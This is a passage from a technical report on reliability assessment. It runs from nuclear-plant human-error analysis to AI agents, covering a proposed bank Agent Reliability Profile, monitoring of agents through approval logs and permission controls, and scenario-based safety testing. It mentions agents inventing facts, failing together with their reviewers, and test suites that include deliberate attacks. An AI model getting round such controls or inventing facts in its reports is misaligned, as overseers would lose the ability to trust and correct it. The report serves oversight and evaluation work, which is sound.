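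The error probability depends heavily on how an analyst rates the displays. With normal displays, it is 4%. If a second analyst rates them "misleading" instead of "poor", the multiplier is 50 and the probability rises to 67%. An average over the three conditions would describe none of them well.

### After the first mistake

Operators who misread a situation once may well misread it again, and a colleague looking at the same screen may make the same mistake. THERP adjusts for this with five levels of dependence. If N is the chance of the second error on its own, these formulas give its chance after a first error:

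| Dependence | Chance of a second error | If N is 1% | Chance of both errors, if each alone is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 50% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

An analyst chooses the level of dependence by considering, for example, whether the same people perform both tasks close together in time. Even at low dependence, the formula gives the most careful checker at least a 5% chance of missing the first person's mistake, so a second check can reduce errors at most 20-fold. The fractions are conventions that make expert judgment easier to apply, and analysts need other evidence to know whether they fit a particular pair of tasks.

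### Testing the predictions on real crews

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supported two large studies that compared such predictions with what operators did. In the first, 14 licensed crews handled simulated accidents in Halden, Norway, while 13 teams of analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail at each task. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* explains that the crews didn't know in advance which accidents they would face, and the staff who analysed their performance didn't know the predictions.

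The conditions made an enormous difference to the same crews' error rates:

| Task | Failures in easier conditions | Failures in harder conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate a ruptured steam generator in time | 1 of 14 crews | 7 of 14, with a second pipe break and no radiation readings |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10, with two of three level gauges faulty |
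| Deal with a faulty relief valve within five minutes | 0 of 7, when it would not close | 7 of 7, when it leaked after closing |

Pooling all the attempts at the first task gives an error rate of 29%, which is four times the rate for the easier version and far below the rate for the harder one. Time also mattered, since all seven crews that missed the deadline for emergency cooling met a second deadline 25 minutes later.

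A count of successes also does not show how the crews succeeded. Of the three that started emergency cooling in time despite the faulty gauges, two had mishandled an earlier step and raised the pressure. The high pressure triggered a different instruction to start cooling, so these two crews started it without noticing that the gauges were faulty. An automatic test that checked only the final state would have counted both as full successes.

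The analysts were right about which tasks were hardest more often than about the error rates. For the steam-generator accidents, the error rates they predicted as a group were lower for the easier of the difficult tasks, but hardly differed among the easy ones. Individual teams often got the order wrong. Even after the NRC study excluded the highest and lowest prediction for each task, the rest typically differed by a factor of about 100. For the loss-of-feedwater accidents, they differed by a factor of ten or slightly more.

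Many teams were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. One predicted a 2.5% chance that a crew would miss the leaking valve, but all seven did. It had assumed that crews following the emergency procedure would diagnose the problem correctly. Other teams identified the right difficulties but didn't raise their error probabilities to match.

Many teams made the opposite mistake when they accounted for dependence between tasks. They reasoned that crews who missed the first deadline for emergency cooling were likely to miss the second, so they rated the second task as harder. But the extra time made the faulty gauges easier to spot. One team predicted a 31% failure rate where no crew failed. No method consistently overestimated or underestimated failure rates, so a regulator couldn't rely on any of them for a safe upper limit.

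Fourteen crews are too few to check small probabilities. If none of the 14 fails, the study's 90% range for the true error rate runs from about 1 in 10,000 to 13%, so two predictions that differ by a factor of a thousand could both fit the result. The evidence on the hardest tasks is much stronger because some crews failed them. Each crew also worked without one of its usual members and on screens unlike those at its own plant, which may have raised the error rates.

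The second study used four crews at an American plant. It tested several methods and had at least two teams apply each one, to separate the effect of the method from that of the people using it. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, report that all four crews failed the hardest task, three failed the next hardest, and none failed the other two. Most predictions ranked the tasks correctly, apart from some confusion between the hardest two, but many again underestimated the hardest.

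Teams using the same method usually produced error probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. SPAR-H was less consistent than the other methods. Liao and colleagues traced much of the spread to decisions the methods left open, such as when to assume a crew would recover from a mistake or how severe to rate a condition. A more detailed analysis helped teams understand an accident but didn't always improve their numbers. The teams had visited the plant and interviewed its trainers, and some had taken part in the first study, so analysts with less preparation might do worse.

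*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) found significant agreement between the two studies about the methods' strengths and weaknesses. The NRC now has a more structured method, IDHEAS-ECA, in which analysts assess separately how people detect a problem, understand it, decide, act and coordinate with other teams. It covers diagnosis, which several older methods neglected. It still relies on analysts to describe the conditions, so the most useful test would be whether different teams now reach similar numbers.

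### What carries over to AI agents

Pan and colleagues argue that reliability engineering still applies to AI if developers reinterpret some of its terms. For example, retraining an agent or tightening its permissions counts as a repair. The difference between rare and frequent demands carries over easily. A customer-service agent acts thousands of times a day, so a pfd of 1 in 1,000 means several failures daily. An agent that has to reverse a bad software update may act only twice a year, so months without an incident would give its owner almost no evidence of whether it will work.

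The arithmetic of failure-free tests also applies to AI agents, but the sample size is the number of independent tasks rather than the number of runs. Running each of τ-bench's 26 sound airline tasks five times gives 130 runs but only 26 samples of what customers ask for. Suppose an agent always passes or always fails any given task. If it passed all 130 runs, an evaluator could claim with 99% confidence only that it fails at most 16% of such tasks. To claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, the evaluator would need the agent to pass 4,603 different tasks without a failure, sampled in the proportions that customers bring them.

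Few agents stay the same long enough to complete such a test. Pan and colleagues would treat even a self-improving agent's change to itself as a new version that developers must test again. Engineers can freeze a reactor's software for decades, but a firm that updates its agent every week would need either thousands of new tasks a week or a convincing reason why some of the old results still apply.

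The argument from fault-free software doesn't apply to AI agents. An assessor can believe a small shutdown program has no faults, because its specification is short and people can inspect the code. Nobody has a comparable reason to think a large language model will handle every request correctly, so the evidence for agents has to come mostly from testing and use. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a less capable system can still be highly reliable within its limits. This is a reason to give an agent a narrow job whose demands developers can list.

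THERP's warning about second checks applies especially to agents. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so it is wrong to multiply their error rates. When an agent and its reviewer each have an error rate of 1%, a mistake would get past both once in 10,000 tasks if their errors were independent, but about once in 200 with high dependence on THERP's scale. Nuclear analysts have to guess the level of dependence, but evaluators of agents can measure it by collecting the first agent's real mistakes and counting how many the reviewer misses.

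SPAR-H's multipliers for stress and fatigue have no obvious equivalent in software, and there is no reason to expect its numbers for poor displays to fit an agent reading badly formatted data. But evaluators can still measure a separate error rate for each condition, as in Rabanser and colleagues' robustness tests. To detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% with 80% probability, an evaluator needs about 2,300 independent tasks under each condition. Running that many tasks is impractical with licensed reactor crews but feasible with many agents. Evaluators can also combine conditions to test whether their effects multiply, which users of SPAR-H have to assume.

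Reactor operators work from written procedures, and Pan and colleagues recommend something similar for agents. They would specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, including when it must stop or ask for help, but give it no more authority than an untrusted computer account. A trained operator can judge when a procedure doesn't fit the situation, as the Halden crews often had to, but an agent may judge wrongly. The researchers therefore want the most important limits built into the agent's permissions, which it can't override.

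## Agent Reliability Profiles in financial services

A bank that strictly limits an agent's permissions still has to tell its board, customers and supervisors what the limits are and how it knows they work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft circulated for comment in September, proposes a standard document for this, the Agent Reliability Profile. It replaces a reliability score with a specific, falsifiable claim about one deployed agent.

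Mike Hsu used to head the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator. The draft comes from a working group at MLCommons, a non-profit consortium best known for benchmarks of AI hardware. MLCommons (2025) had already published a prototype "maturity ladder" for agent products, which rates a product separately on each task. The criteria include whether the agent can do the task and whether it is "bounded", MLCommons' term for staying within the tasks it supports.

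The Profile covers a deployment rather than a product because a bank's own settings change the risk. An agent with read-only access to a test system is much less dangerous than the same agent with a password to the live one. A deployment includes the model version, scaffold, tools, credentials, hosting and a named owner.

Banks already use AI agents. At DBS, about 1,500 employees use them to draft credit assessments. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026), BNY and DBS use agents for back-office work but limit their autonomy. In April 2026, however, US banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on model risk management.

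### The four parts of the claim

Every Profile claims that an agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated domain, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. Hsu and colleagues write this scope as:

scope = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier, O the operational design domain, A⁺ and A⁻ the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and C the control envelope. If the agent operates outside any of these, the claim no longer applies.

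The autonomy tier describes how much the agent does and who takes over when it can't continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the task | Not applicable | Drafting a summary of a company's results |
| T1 | Helps with single steps that a person starts | The person | Drafting an email to a client |
| T2 | Does a multi-step task, but a person approves every material action | The person | Filling in a loan application, with a pause before each change to the records |
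| T3 | Does the whole task and asks for help when unsure or when a defined hazard appears | The person, after a handoff | Closing low-risk trading alerts and escalating the others |
| T4 | Works without approval inside limits that software enforces | The system, by moving to a tested safe state | Accepting or declining card payments in milliseconds |

An agent whose limits or fallback nobody has specified gets the status U, for "unprofiled".

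The tier depends on how people behave as well as the settings. If the software requires approval but the logs show analysts accepting everything without reading it, the agent is at T3, regardless of the bank's policy. A higher tier isn't always riskier. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent whose supervisor has stopped paying attention.

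The operational design domain, an idea from automated driving, here covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. The draft lists 52 candidate use cases, from mortgage origination to internal audit. Banks will have to write a separate definition for each combination of use case, customer group and jurisdiction. The agent should also recognise requests outside its domain. For example, an agent that researches markets should refuse to handle a margin call (a demand that a client put up more money to cover a position).

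The classes of action run from reading data to giving other agents powers:

| Class | Kind of action | How hard it is to undo |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | Read; analyse | Nothing to undo |
| A3, A4 | Draft for a person; recommend | Fully reversible |
| A5 | Write to internal records | Reversible |
| A6 | Commit internally, such as closing a case | Partly reversible |
| A7 | Contact customers or other outsiders | Hard to reverse |
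| A8 | Make limited transactions, such as blocking a card | Partly reversible |
| A9 | Move funds | Irreversible |
| A10 | File a report with a regulator | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 | Change access rights or live systems | Irreversible, and increases other risks |
| A12 | Create other agents or give them credentials | Extends what the agent can do |

On this scale, an agent that reads data with no supervision is a lower risk than one that prepares a wire transfer for one-click approval. Reading can still be risky if the data are sensitive, so the Profile records data sensitivity separately. Several agents together can do something that none of them is allowed to do alone, for instance if one retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. The bank then has to profile and test them as one system.

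The control envelope is everything that contains the agent. The draft lists 55 controls, including read-only credentials, caps on transactions, approval gates, a kill switch and the ability to reverse changes. The Profile records which of these the bank uses and whether they work. Hsu and colleagues leave the choice of controls to the bank and its regulators.

### Floors, sources and expiry dates

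A floor is a minimum requirement: if the agent fails one, the bank can't issue the Profile, however well the agent does on its tasks overall. Hsu and colleagues recommend many of the same metrics as the Princeton researchers but don't combine them into an overall score. They also want the bank to set its floors before testing starts.

Each important entry in a Profile shows its source: a measurement, the running configuration, a signed document or a statement from a named owner. An entry can also be marked as absent. If a bank's policy gives the agent read-only access but the agent's password lets it change records, the Profile has to show the conflict.

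In both of the draft's detailed examples, a Profile lasts one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. A Profile ordinarily becomes void if the bank:

- moves the agent into a new domain or allows a more consequential class of action
- removes a critical control or widens the agent's access
- changes the agent's owner or the way it delegates to other agents
- changes the model or scaffold in a way that can alter the behaviour it tested.

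Smaller changes may require only a partial retest. The draft also raises the option of having every Profile expire after a set number of days unless the bank renews it.

### Who did the testing?

A Profile has the same structure at all three levels of assurance, but the evidence is stronger at each higher level. A separate flag shows whether the agent has also been tested on a shared benchmark.

| | What happens | What the bank may claim | What it may not claim |
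|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, Asserted | Software compiles the bank's documents and settings, and a named owner signs the result | This is what the bank believes it has deployed | That anyone has tested the agent |
| Level 2, Validated | The bank tests the agent in its own environment | No critical control failed under the conditions tested | That the testing was independent |
| Level 3, Verified | A qualified outside assessor runs the same tests there | The same, with an independent tester | That the result is comparable with other agents' |
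| Benchmark flag | An outside assessor runs the agent in a shared environment, on hidden scenarios that change over time | The result is comparable with other institutions' under those conditions | Any extra assurance about the agent's behaviour in real use |

Each of the four parts of the claim can have its own level, and the headline level is the lowest of the four. If an outside firm verifies the domain, actions and controls but the bank only asserts that people check the agent's work, the whole Profile is at Level 1. As with a floor for test results, strong evidence on one part can't make up for weak evidence on another.

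The benchmark flag doesn't count towards the level. A shared environment makes agents comparable by removing the data, tools and working habits specific to each bank, so a good result there may not carry over to a bank's own systems. The flag might still help small banks that can't afford to test agents themselves.

### Testing an agent that investigates suspicious payments

Banks use software that raises an alert when a customer's transactions look suspicious, and analysts decide whether to close each alert or take it further. One of the draft's examples is an agent that investigates alerts about structuring (splitting cash into small deposits to stay below the reporting limit) and about money that passes rapidly through an account.

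The claim is that, at T2, the agent is reliable at reading, analysing, drafting and recommending when it triages these alerts for retail customers. An analyst approves each decision, the agent has read-only access to customer data, and the system records the agent's evidence. The agent may not close a case, freeze an account, contact a customer or file a report. Alerts about sanctions evasion or terrorist financing are outside its domain.

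Hsu and colleagues give general rules for proving each part of a claim false. Applied to this agent, they lead to tests such as these:

| Part of the claim | Test | Result that would falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | Insert wrong recommendations and read the approval logs | Analysts approve them without checking |
| Domain | Give the agent an alert about sanctions evasion | It carries on and recommends a decision |
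| Actions | Inspect the permissions on the agent's account | The account can close cases, even if the agent never has |
| Controls | Compare the running system with its documents | The system isn't keeping the promised record |
| Floor on invented facts | Check the agent's written accounts against the case files | An account contains an invented fact |

The analysts can fail their test even if nothing is wrong with the agent. Suppose the bank inserts 20 wrong recommendations, which it intercepts before they do any harm, and the analysts approve 14 of them. The agent is then effectively working at T3, so the claim of T2 is false. The draft doesn't say how many the analysts would have to catch. Twenty is also too few to estimate their catch rate precisely. Even if they catch 19, the 95% interval runs from 75% to almost 100%.

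The approval logs are hard to interpret without the agent's error rate. If analysts reject 1% of recommendations, they may be catching every mistake by an agent that is wrong 1% of the time. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time, they are missing at least nine mistakes in ten. As agents improve, the logs of careful and careless analysts will look more alike, and the bank will have to rely more on deliberately inserted mistakes to tell them apart.

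A more basic gap is that the example sets no minimum share of correct recommendations. Level 2 tests would measure that share and the Profile would report it, but the floors cover only forbidden actions, invented facts, recognising alerts from outside the domain and the handling of customer data. The agent could therefore meet every floor and still recommend closing many genuine cases of money laundering.

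### Can the agent tell when it has left its domain?

Operational design domains for AI in general predate this draft. Khlaaf proposed them in March 2023 in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits (a later copy is dated June 2026). Khlaaf argued that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable use. Aviation authorities likewise approve a particular design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general.

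Khlaaf divided an AI system's domain into its application, the people involved, the ways harm can arise, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at risk. Assessors would search each category for hazards, but the paper did not cover estimating how likely each hazard is. Hsu and colleagues add permitted actions, floors and an expiry date, but leave fairness to other rules. An agent could therefore meet its Profile and still recommend customers of one nationality for further investigation unfairly often.

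A written domain is useful during operation only if something checks it. In a May 2026 position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues propose three separate checks. The system first checks the agent's plan against its instructions and rules, then checks whether current conditions are within the domain, and then checks each action as the agent carries it out. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. The system blocks the visit to one room because staff are carrying out a clinical procedure there. The corridor to another is dim but within the domain, so the robot may use it at a limited speed.

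Each check gives a conditional guarantee, which states how likely a property is to hold if certain assumptions are true. The probabilities combine like this:

chance that everything is safe = chance the plan is acceptable × chance conditions are within the domain, given an acceptable plan × chance the actions are safe, given both

If a bank knows only the overall probability that each of the three checks holds, it can still calculate the minimum probability that all three hold together by adding the three probabilities and subtracting 2. For example, if each check holds 99% of the time, all three hold together at least 97% of the time.

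Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check could replace the three, because the information for each becomes available at a different time. This is convincing for the robot, which can't determine in the morning whether a corridor will be blocked in the afternoon. But the checks may still be inaccurate, because the system has to estimate current conditions before it can give a verdict, and that estimate may be wrong.

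For the bank's agent, some conditions are easy to check. Software can read the customer's country, account type and payment size before each step. It is much harder to check whether an alert concerns structuring or terrorist financing, because that may be what the investigation has to find out. Bensalem and colleagues would like guarantees to weaken gradually as a system moves away from its assumptions. This requires a way to measure how far the system has moved, which exists for quantities such as time and speed but not yet for the meaning of a request or a plan.

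The rate at which the agent fails to recognise alerts outside its domain is therefore another error rate. Suppose 200 of 10,000 alerts are outside the domain, and the agent recognises 90% of them. It will handle the other 20 as ordinary alerts. If it also wrongly stops on 5% of the alerts it should handle, the analysts will receive 670 escalations, of which only 180 are outside the domain.

The draft requires agents to recognize such cases at a rate "above the mandatory threshold" but gives no number. Even with a number, a bank would need to know how common these alerts are. If their share rises from 2% to 10%, the same agent will mishandle 100 of them instead of 20. The bank could detect this increase by having analysts check a random sample of the alerts that the agent accepted.

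### Does a floor need an error rate?

Some floors can be checked without running hundreds of tests. If the agent has no credential for filing reports with the authorities, an inspector can confirm that from the settings. This is partly why restricting an agent's permissions is attractive. However, the example's floor also forbids attempts to file a report, and permissions can't stop an agent from trying.

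How often the agent tries and how often it invents facts are both matters of its behaviour. Bensalem and colleagues make the same distinction about their domain check, which gives a yes or no for each input but needs a probability across many inputs. If a bank finds no invented facts in 300 of the agent's written accounts, the arithmetic used for reactor software lets it claim with 95% confidence only that at most 1% of accounts contain one. At 10,000 alerts a month, up to 100 accounts could still contain invented facts.

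A floor of "no invented facts" also gets stricter as the number of tests rises. An agent that invents something in one account out of 1,000 has a 74% chance of passing 300 checks, but only a 5% chance of passing 3,000. A bank could therefore improve its agent's chances of passing by testing less. The draft says a test plan should set the number of runs, but it gives no minimum and lists the right number of repeats as an open question. A better floor would be "invented facts in at most one account in 1,000, with 95% confidence, on the bank's own mix of alerts". An agent would need to produce 2,995 accounts in a row without an invented fact to meet it.

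Khlaaf objects to measuring software as if it were a machine part that wears out, because software fails systematically, as a result of its design, rather than at random. That is a good reason to look for the cause of every failure, but systematic failures still produce an error rate, as they do in a reactor's protection software.

Bensalem and colleagues doubt that the standard formulas apply to agents, because each step depends on earlier ones and the same instruction can lead to different plans. Different plans aren't a problem in themselves, since results can vary and still be independent, as coin tosses do. Dependence between steps doesn't matter if the bank counts whole alerts, draws them at random and starts a fresh session for each, but it would matter if the agent carried its memory from one alert to the next.

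The mix of cases is a bigger problem. Hsu and colleagues recommend a balanced set of scenarios, including tool failures, contradictory instructions and delayed handoffs. This set exposes faults well, but such problems are far more common in it than in an ordinary working day. The share of scenarios that the agent fails is therefore not its error rate in use, and estimating that rate from the test results requires further steps.

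### When the model changes every month

Almost any new model could alter the behaviour a bank tested. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and followed it with GPT-6.2 Astra by November. In the draft's example, a vendor updates the model behind a bank's payments agent. The Profile is suspended until the bank retests the agent, and the bank's governance committee sees the suspension in its inventory the same day.

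If a bank switches to each monthly update before spending a week testing it, the bank will have no valid Profile for almost a quarter of the time. It can avoid this gap by running the new version alongside the old one, without letting the new one act, until the tests are finished. The bank can also skip some updates if the vendor still offers the old version. But it may not notice every change that a hosting company makes.

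According to Bensalem and colleagues, a conditional guarantee keeps its structure when the model changes, but its probabilities must be re-estimated from new runs. The same should be true of a Profile. A new model doesn't change the agent's permissions or the wording of its domain, so the bank can keep those entries and retest only the agent's behaviour.

The bank could save some of that testing by running both versions on the same 3,000 past alerts and comparing their recommendations. If they all match, the bank can be 95% confident that the new version would recommend something different on at most 0.1% of similar alerts. The new version's error rate on those alerts can then be at most 0.1 percentage points higher than the old version's. If some recommendations differ, analysts need to review only those. An agent's answers also vary from run to run, so the bank should compare repeated runs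 of the old version to see how much difference to expect by chance. Comparing recommendations would not reveal invented facts in the written accounts, which need a separate check.

Evidence about human approval is the hardest to renew when the agent is updated. Hsu and colleagues consider the bank's own approval logs indispensable, even when an outside assessor tests everything else. But before an update goes live, all the logs come from analysts working with the old version. If the new version makes more convincing mistakes, analysts who used to catch errors may start to miss them, and the bank will find out only after the switch, unless it stages a trial first.

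Many banks also build their agents on shared platforms. BNY says that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its platform, Eliza. For these platforms, the draft proposes a Platform Baseline Profile, which limits what any agent on the platform can do but does not cover the quality of its work. Individual agents can then rely on the platform's controls instead of proving each one again.

This saves a lot of testing, but a single agent that exceeds the ceiling disproves the platform's claim and voids every Profile that depends on it. A material change to the platform also voids them. Hsu and colleagues also want platforms to track which agents use which components, so that an update voids only the Profiles it directly affects. That would help when one tool changes, but much less when the change is to a model that most of the agents use.

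### No results from banks yet

The draft contains no field results and names no bank that has completed a Profile or supervisor that has adopted Profiles. Public responses to it are hard to find. Its five-phase programme is still a plan. In the first phase, two institutions would have to describe the same agent in the same words. Banks would then compile Level 1 Profiles and record the cost, and could stop if the Profiles proved expensive or useless for making decisions.

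In the next phase, banks would run the Level 2 tests on their own agents. Hsu and colleagues would count the phase as a success if the results were surprising, for instance if they revealed controls that are documented but not in place. This is a good test of whether Profiles are worth having. Level 3 and the benchmark flag are further off because nobody has decided what qualifies an independent assessor and the shared test environment doesn't exist yet.

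Hsu and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. Banks have an incentive to describe their agents favourably, and Levels 1 and 2 rely on the banks' own evidence. Tests can't reproduce everything about real use, and an agent's behaviour can drift between tests. Banks with a mixture of old systems may not be able to list all the tools an agent can reach, and Hsu and colleagues ask readers of the draft whether to accommodate these banks or treat an incomplete list as a failing.

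In the bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, the OCC (2026) said that US agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. In an autumn framework, the OCC (2026) tells examiners to consider what an agent may do, the consequences if it fails, how much agency the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. In reasoning similar to the draft's classes of action, the OCC notes that a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents.

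State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has given them another set of questions, documents and risk tiers (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Outside government, the Responsible AI Institute classifies AI systems in finance on 12 dimensions, including autonomy and exposure to data. *Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) proposes an "Agentic Job Description" that sets out an agent's boundaries and how to judge its work, but supports it with only two conceptual case studies.

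These schemes overlap, but a bank that describes the same agent under several of them may not get comparable results. In July, MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026) asked the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, to develop shared conventions for autonomy, operating context, actions and controls, which are the four parts of a Profile. Shared conventions would make agents easier to compare, but regulators would still need incident records to find out whether agents with better Profiles cause less harm.

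## Testing by scenario: from driving standards to AI agents

A bank that has written down its agent's operating conditions still has to decide which cases to test. It can't test every combination, and a random sample of ordinary work will contain few dangerous ones. Developers of automated cars had the same problem after Kalra and Paddock showed how many miles of driving it would take to prove a car safe. Most of those miles are uneventful, so developers began to describe the eventful moments and test them directly.

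### Scenarios, hazards and safety cases

A scenario is a unit of testing that describes a situation, including its starting conditions and events. PEGASUS, a German research project that ran from 2016 to 2019, helped establish this approach for motorway driving. Its carmakers and researchers described scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario might be "another car cuts in from the next lane". A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres and a speed of 60 to 130 km/h. A concrete scenario takes one value from each range, so that a simulator can run it. A few dozen logical scenarios can therefore produce thousands of tests, and testers can concentrate on cases where a crash is only just avoidable.

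ISO 34502, a 2022 standard, set out an international framework for using scenarios to evaluate the safety of automated driving. It groups dangerous scenarios by whether they disrupt the car's perception, the movement of surrounding traffic or the car's handling.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes these as the result of "correct but inadequate function". ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers fix or avoid the known hazards and look for unknown ones with varied simulations and road tests. They don't always manage to fix the hazards they find. Waymo had trouble with road closures in November 2026, after similar incidents in May.

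UL 4600 requires the developer to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It doesn't prescribe particular tests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. For an agent that issues refunds, one claim might be that it pays the wrong person at most once in 1,000 requests. The evidence would be test results, and the argument would be the reasons for thinking the tests represent the requests customers will make. A critic can challenge that argument even if every result is correct, for instance by pointing out that none of the test customers had changed banks.

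Lee and colleagues explain why safety cases are harder to write for AI than for aircraft or reactors. Developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. They often have no agreed right answer to score it against, and a supplier may update the model without the owner's consent. Lee and colleagues offer reusable patterns for these situations, including one that compares the AI with whatever it replaces. This comparison is sensible, but a firm can't make it for refunds, for example, if it has never measured how often its own staff get them wrong.

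### Giving each part of the domain a probability

A catalogue of scenarios doesn't show how often each one occurs. Wiesbrock's method, published in September 2026, can supply these frequencies. Its main example is a self-driving train. The modeller starts with an ontology, a structured list of everything that can appear in the operational design domain, such as tracks, signals, weather and people. Each property has a few classes, so a curve might be gentle or sharp. An abstract test case is one combination of classes, such as a sharp curve in fog with a red signal.

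Ten properties with four classes each give over a million combinations, too many for anyone to estimate their probabilities by hand. The modeller therefore specifies only how often each class occurs overall and how the properties depend on each other. An algorithm then calculates a probability for every combination, and testers draw their cases in those proportions.

Dependencies between conditions can matter as much as how often each condition occurs. Suppose 10% of refund requests involve a foreign currency and 5% come without a receipt. If the two are independent, 0.5% of requests combine them. If every request without a receipt also involves a foreign currency, 5% do.

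Ideally, Wiesbrock would divide the domain into classes whose cases are all equally likely to fail, but concedes that this is hardly achievable in practice. Even so, in Wiesbrock's experiments a rough model of the frequencies gave significantly better results than combinatorial testing, which covers combinations of properties regardless of how common they are.

A representative sample can still hide a failure that affects one group. In Wiesbrock's example, a train misses a person with light skin on the track once in 10 billion cases and a person with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the groups are the same size, the average is about one in 100 million, which meets the target even though the train misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. Wiesbrock therefore applies the target to each group separately.

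For a language-model agent, the hardest part is writing the ontology, because customers can ask for anything in any words. Rabanser and colleagues list how to define coverage for agents as an open question. They suggest that grouping similar behaviours or listing failure modes may be more useful than trying to cover the possible inputs.

### A refund agent in four scenarios

A hypothetical refund agent handles requests in four scenarios. Its owner tests it on 500 different requests in each, and counts a failure as severe if the agent pays the wrong person.

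| Scenario | Share of use | Failures in 500 runs | Error rate (95% interval) | Severe failures | Upper limit on severe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary return | 70% | 5 | 1% (0.3–2.3%) | 0 | 0.6% |
| Return of part of an order | 20% | 10 | 2% (1.0–3.6%) | 0 | 0.6% |
| Refund to an expired card | 8% | 25 | 5% (3.3–7.3%) | 1 | 0.9% |
| Parcel reported missing | 2% | 100 | 20% (16.6–23.8%) | 5 | 2.1% |

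The last column gives the highest rate that is compatible with the results at 95% confidence. The agent failed 140 of the 2,000 runs, or 7%, but that figure describes a test in which all four scenarios are equally common. Weighting each error rate by its share of use gives:

overall error rate = 0.70 × 1% + 0.20 × 2% + 0.08 × 5% + 0.02 × 20% = 1.9%

The margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points. If a delivery company starts losing parcels and the rarest scenario grows to 10% of requests while the share of ordinary returns falls by the same amount, the overall error rate rises to 3.4%. The owner can calculate this without another test, as long as the error rate within each scenario stays the same.

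The shares have a margin of error too. If the 2% comes from 20 missing parcels in a log of 1,000 requests, the true share could be anywhere from 1.2% to 3.1%. At 3.1%, the overall error rate would be about 2.1%.

The rate of severe failures has to be calculated separately. Weighted by use, it is an estimated 3.6 per 10,000 requests. When missing parcels become more common, it more than triples to about 12, while the overall error rate doesn't quite double.

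The zeros in the table also don't rule out severe failures. The tests are compatible with a severe failure rate of up to 0.6% on ordinary returns. Because ordinary returns make up 70% of requests, they could add up to 42 severe failures per 10,000 requests, over ten times the estimate for all four scenarios together. The owner would need about 5,800 runs on ordinary returns without a severe failure to bring this upper limit down to the level of the estimate.

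Suppose instead that the agent had passed all 2,000 runs. By the arithmetic of failure-free tests, it would fail at most 0.15% of the time on the test's even mix. On the real mix, the limit is about 0.4%, because the undetected failures could all be in ordinary returns.

The owner could have drawn the 2,000 requests at random from real use. The margin on the overall error rate would have been slightly smaller, at 0.6 points, but only about 40 of the requests would have concerned missing parcels. With eight failures in 40, the interval for that scenario would run from 9% to 36%. Testing by scenario makes the estimate for the rare case much more precise and the overall rate slightly less so, but adding scenarios leaves fewer runs for each. If the owner split the same 2,000 runs among 100 scenarios, each would get 20, and a scenario with no failures could still have an error rate of 14%.

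### Where agents' scenarios come from

One of the most developed methods for language-model agents comes from medicine. *MATRIX* (Lim, He and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that take a patient's history before treatment or after surgery. AI developers, a clinician and a safety specialist listed 17 types of patient behaviour and 28 behaviours that a safe agent should show in response. They then examined each agent behaviour using a set of keywords that help engineers think of ways it could go wrong. For example, an agent that should recognise an emergency might miss it or give the wrong advice about it. This produced 40 hazardous scenarios.

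A language model then plays the patient, the agent under test plays the clinician, and another language model judges the conversation. Lim and colleagues ran 2,100 conversations with five agents, covering 14 hazard scenarios in ten medical specialties. If they spread the conversations evenly, each agent had three for every combination of hazard and specialty, or 30 for each hazard. An agent that passed all 30 could still fail on that hazard almost 10% of the time. These samples are large enough to expose common faults but too small to estimate how often rare ones occur.

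Other researchers have language models write most of the scenarios. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) divides risks into 16 subcategories and starts with seven examples of each. A model expands these into 100 candidates per subcategory, and a filter selects 60 that cover the main ways an agent can fail. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) combines entries from several lists of risks. Each of its tests has a specific violation to look for, a starting state for the agent's tools and a program that checks whether the violation happened. Both frameworks also include deliberate attacks.

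These methods can fill every category on a list, but they miss any category the list leaves out. The coverage record that Hsu and colleagues propose for banks at least makes the known gaps visible, by showing which operating conditions, actions, consequences and safeguards the bank has tested and which it hasn't.

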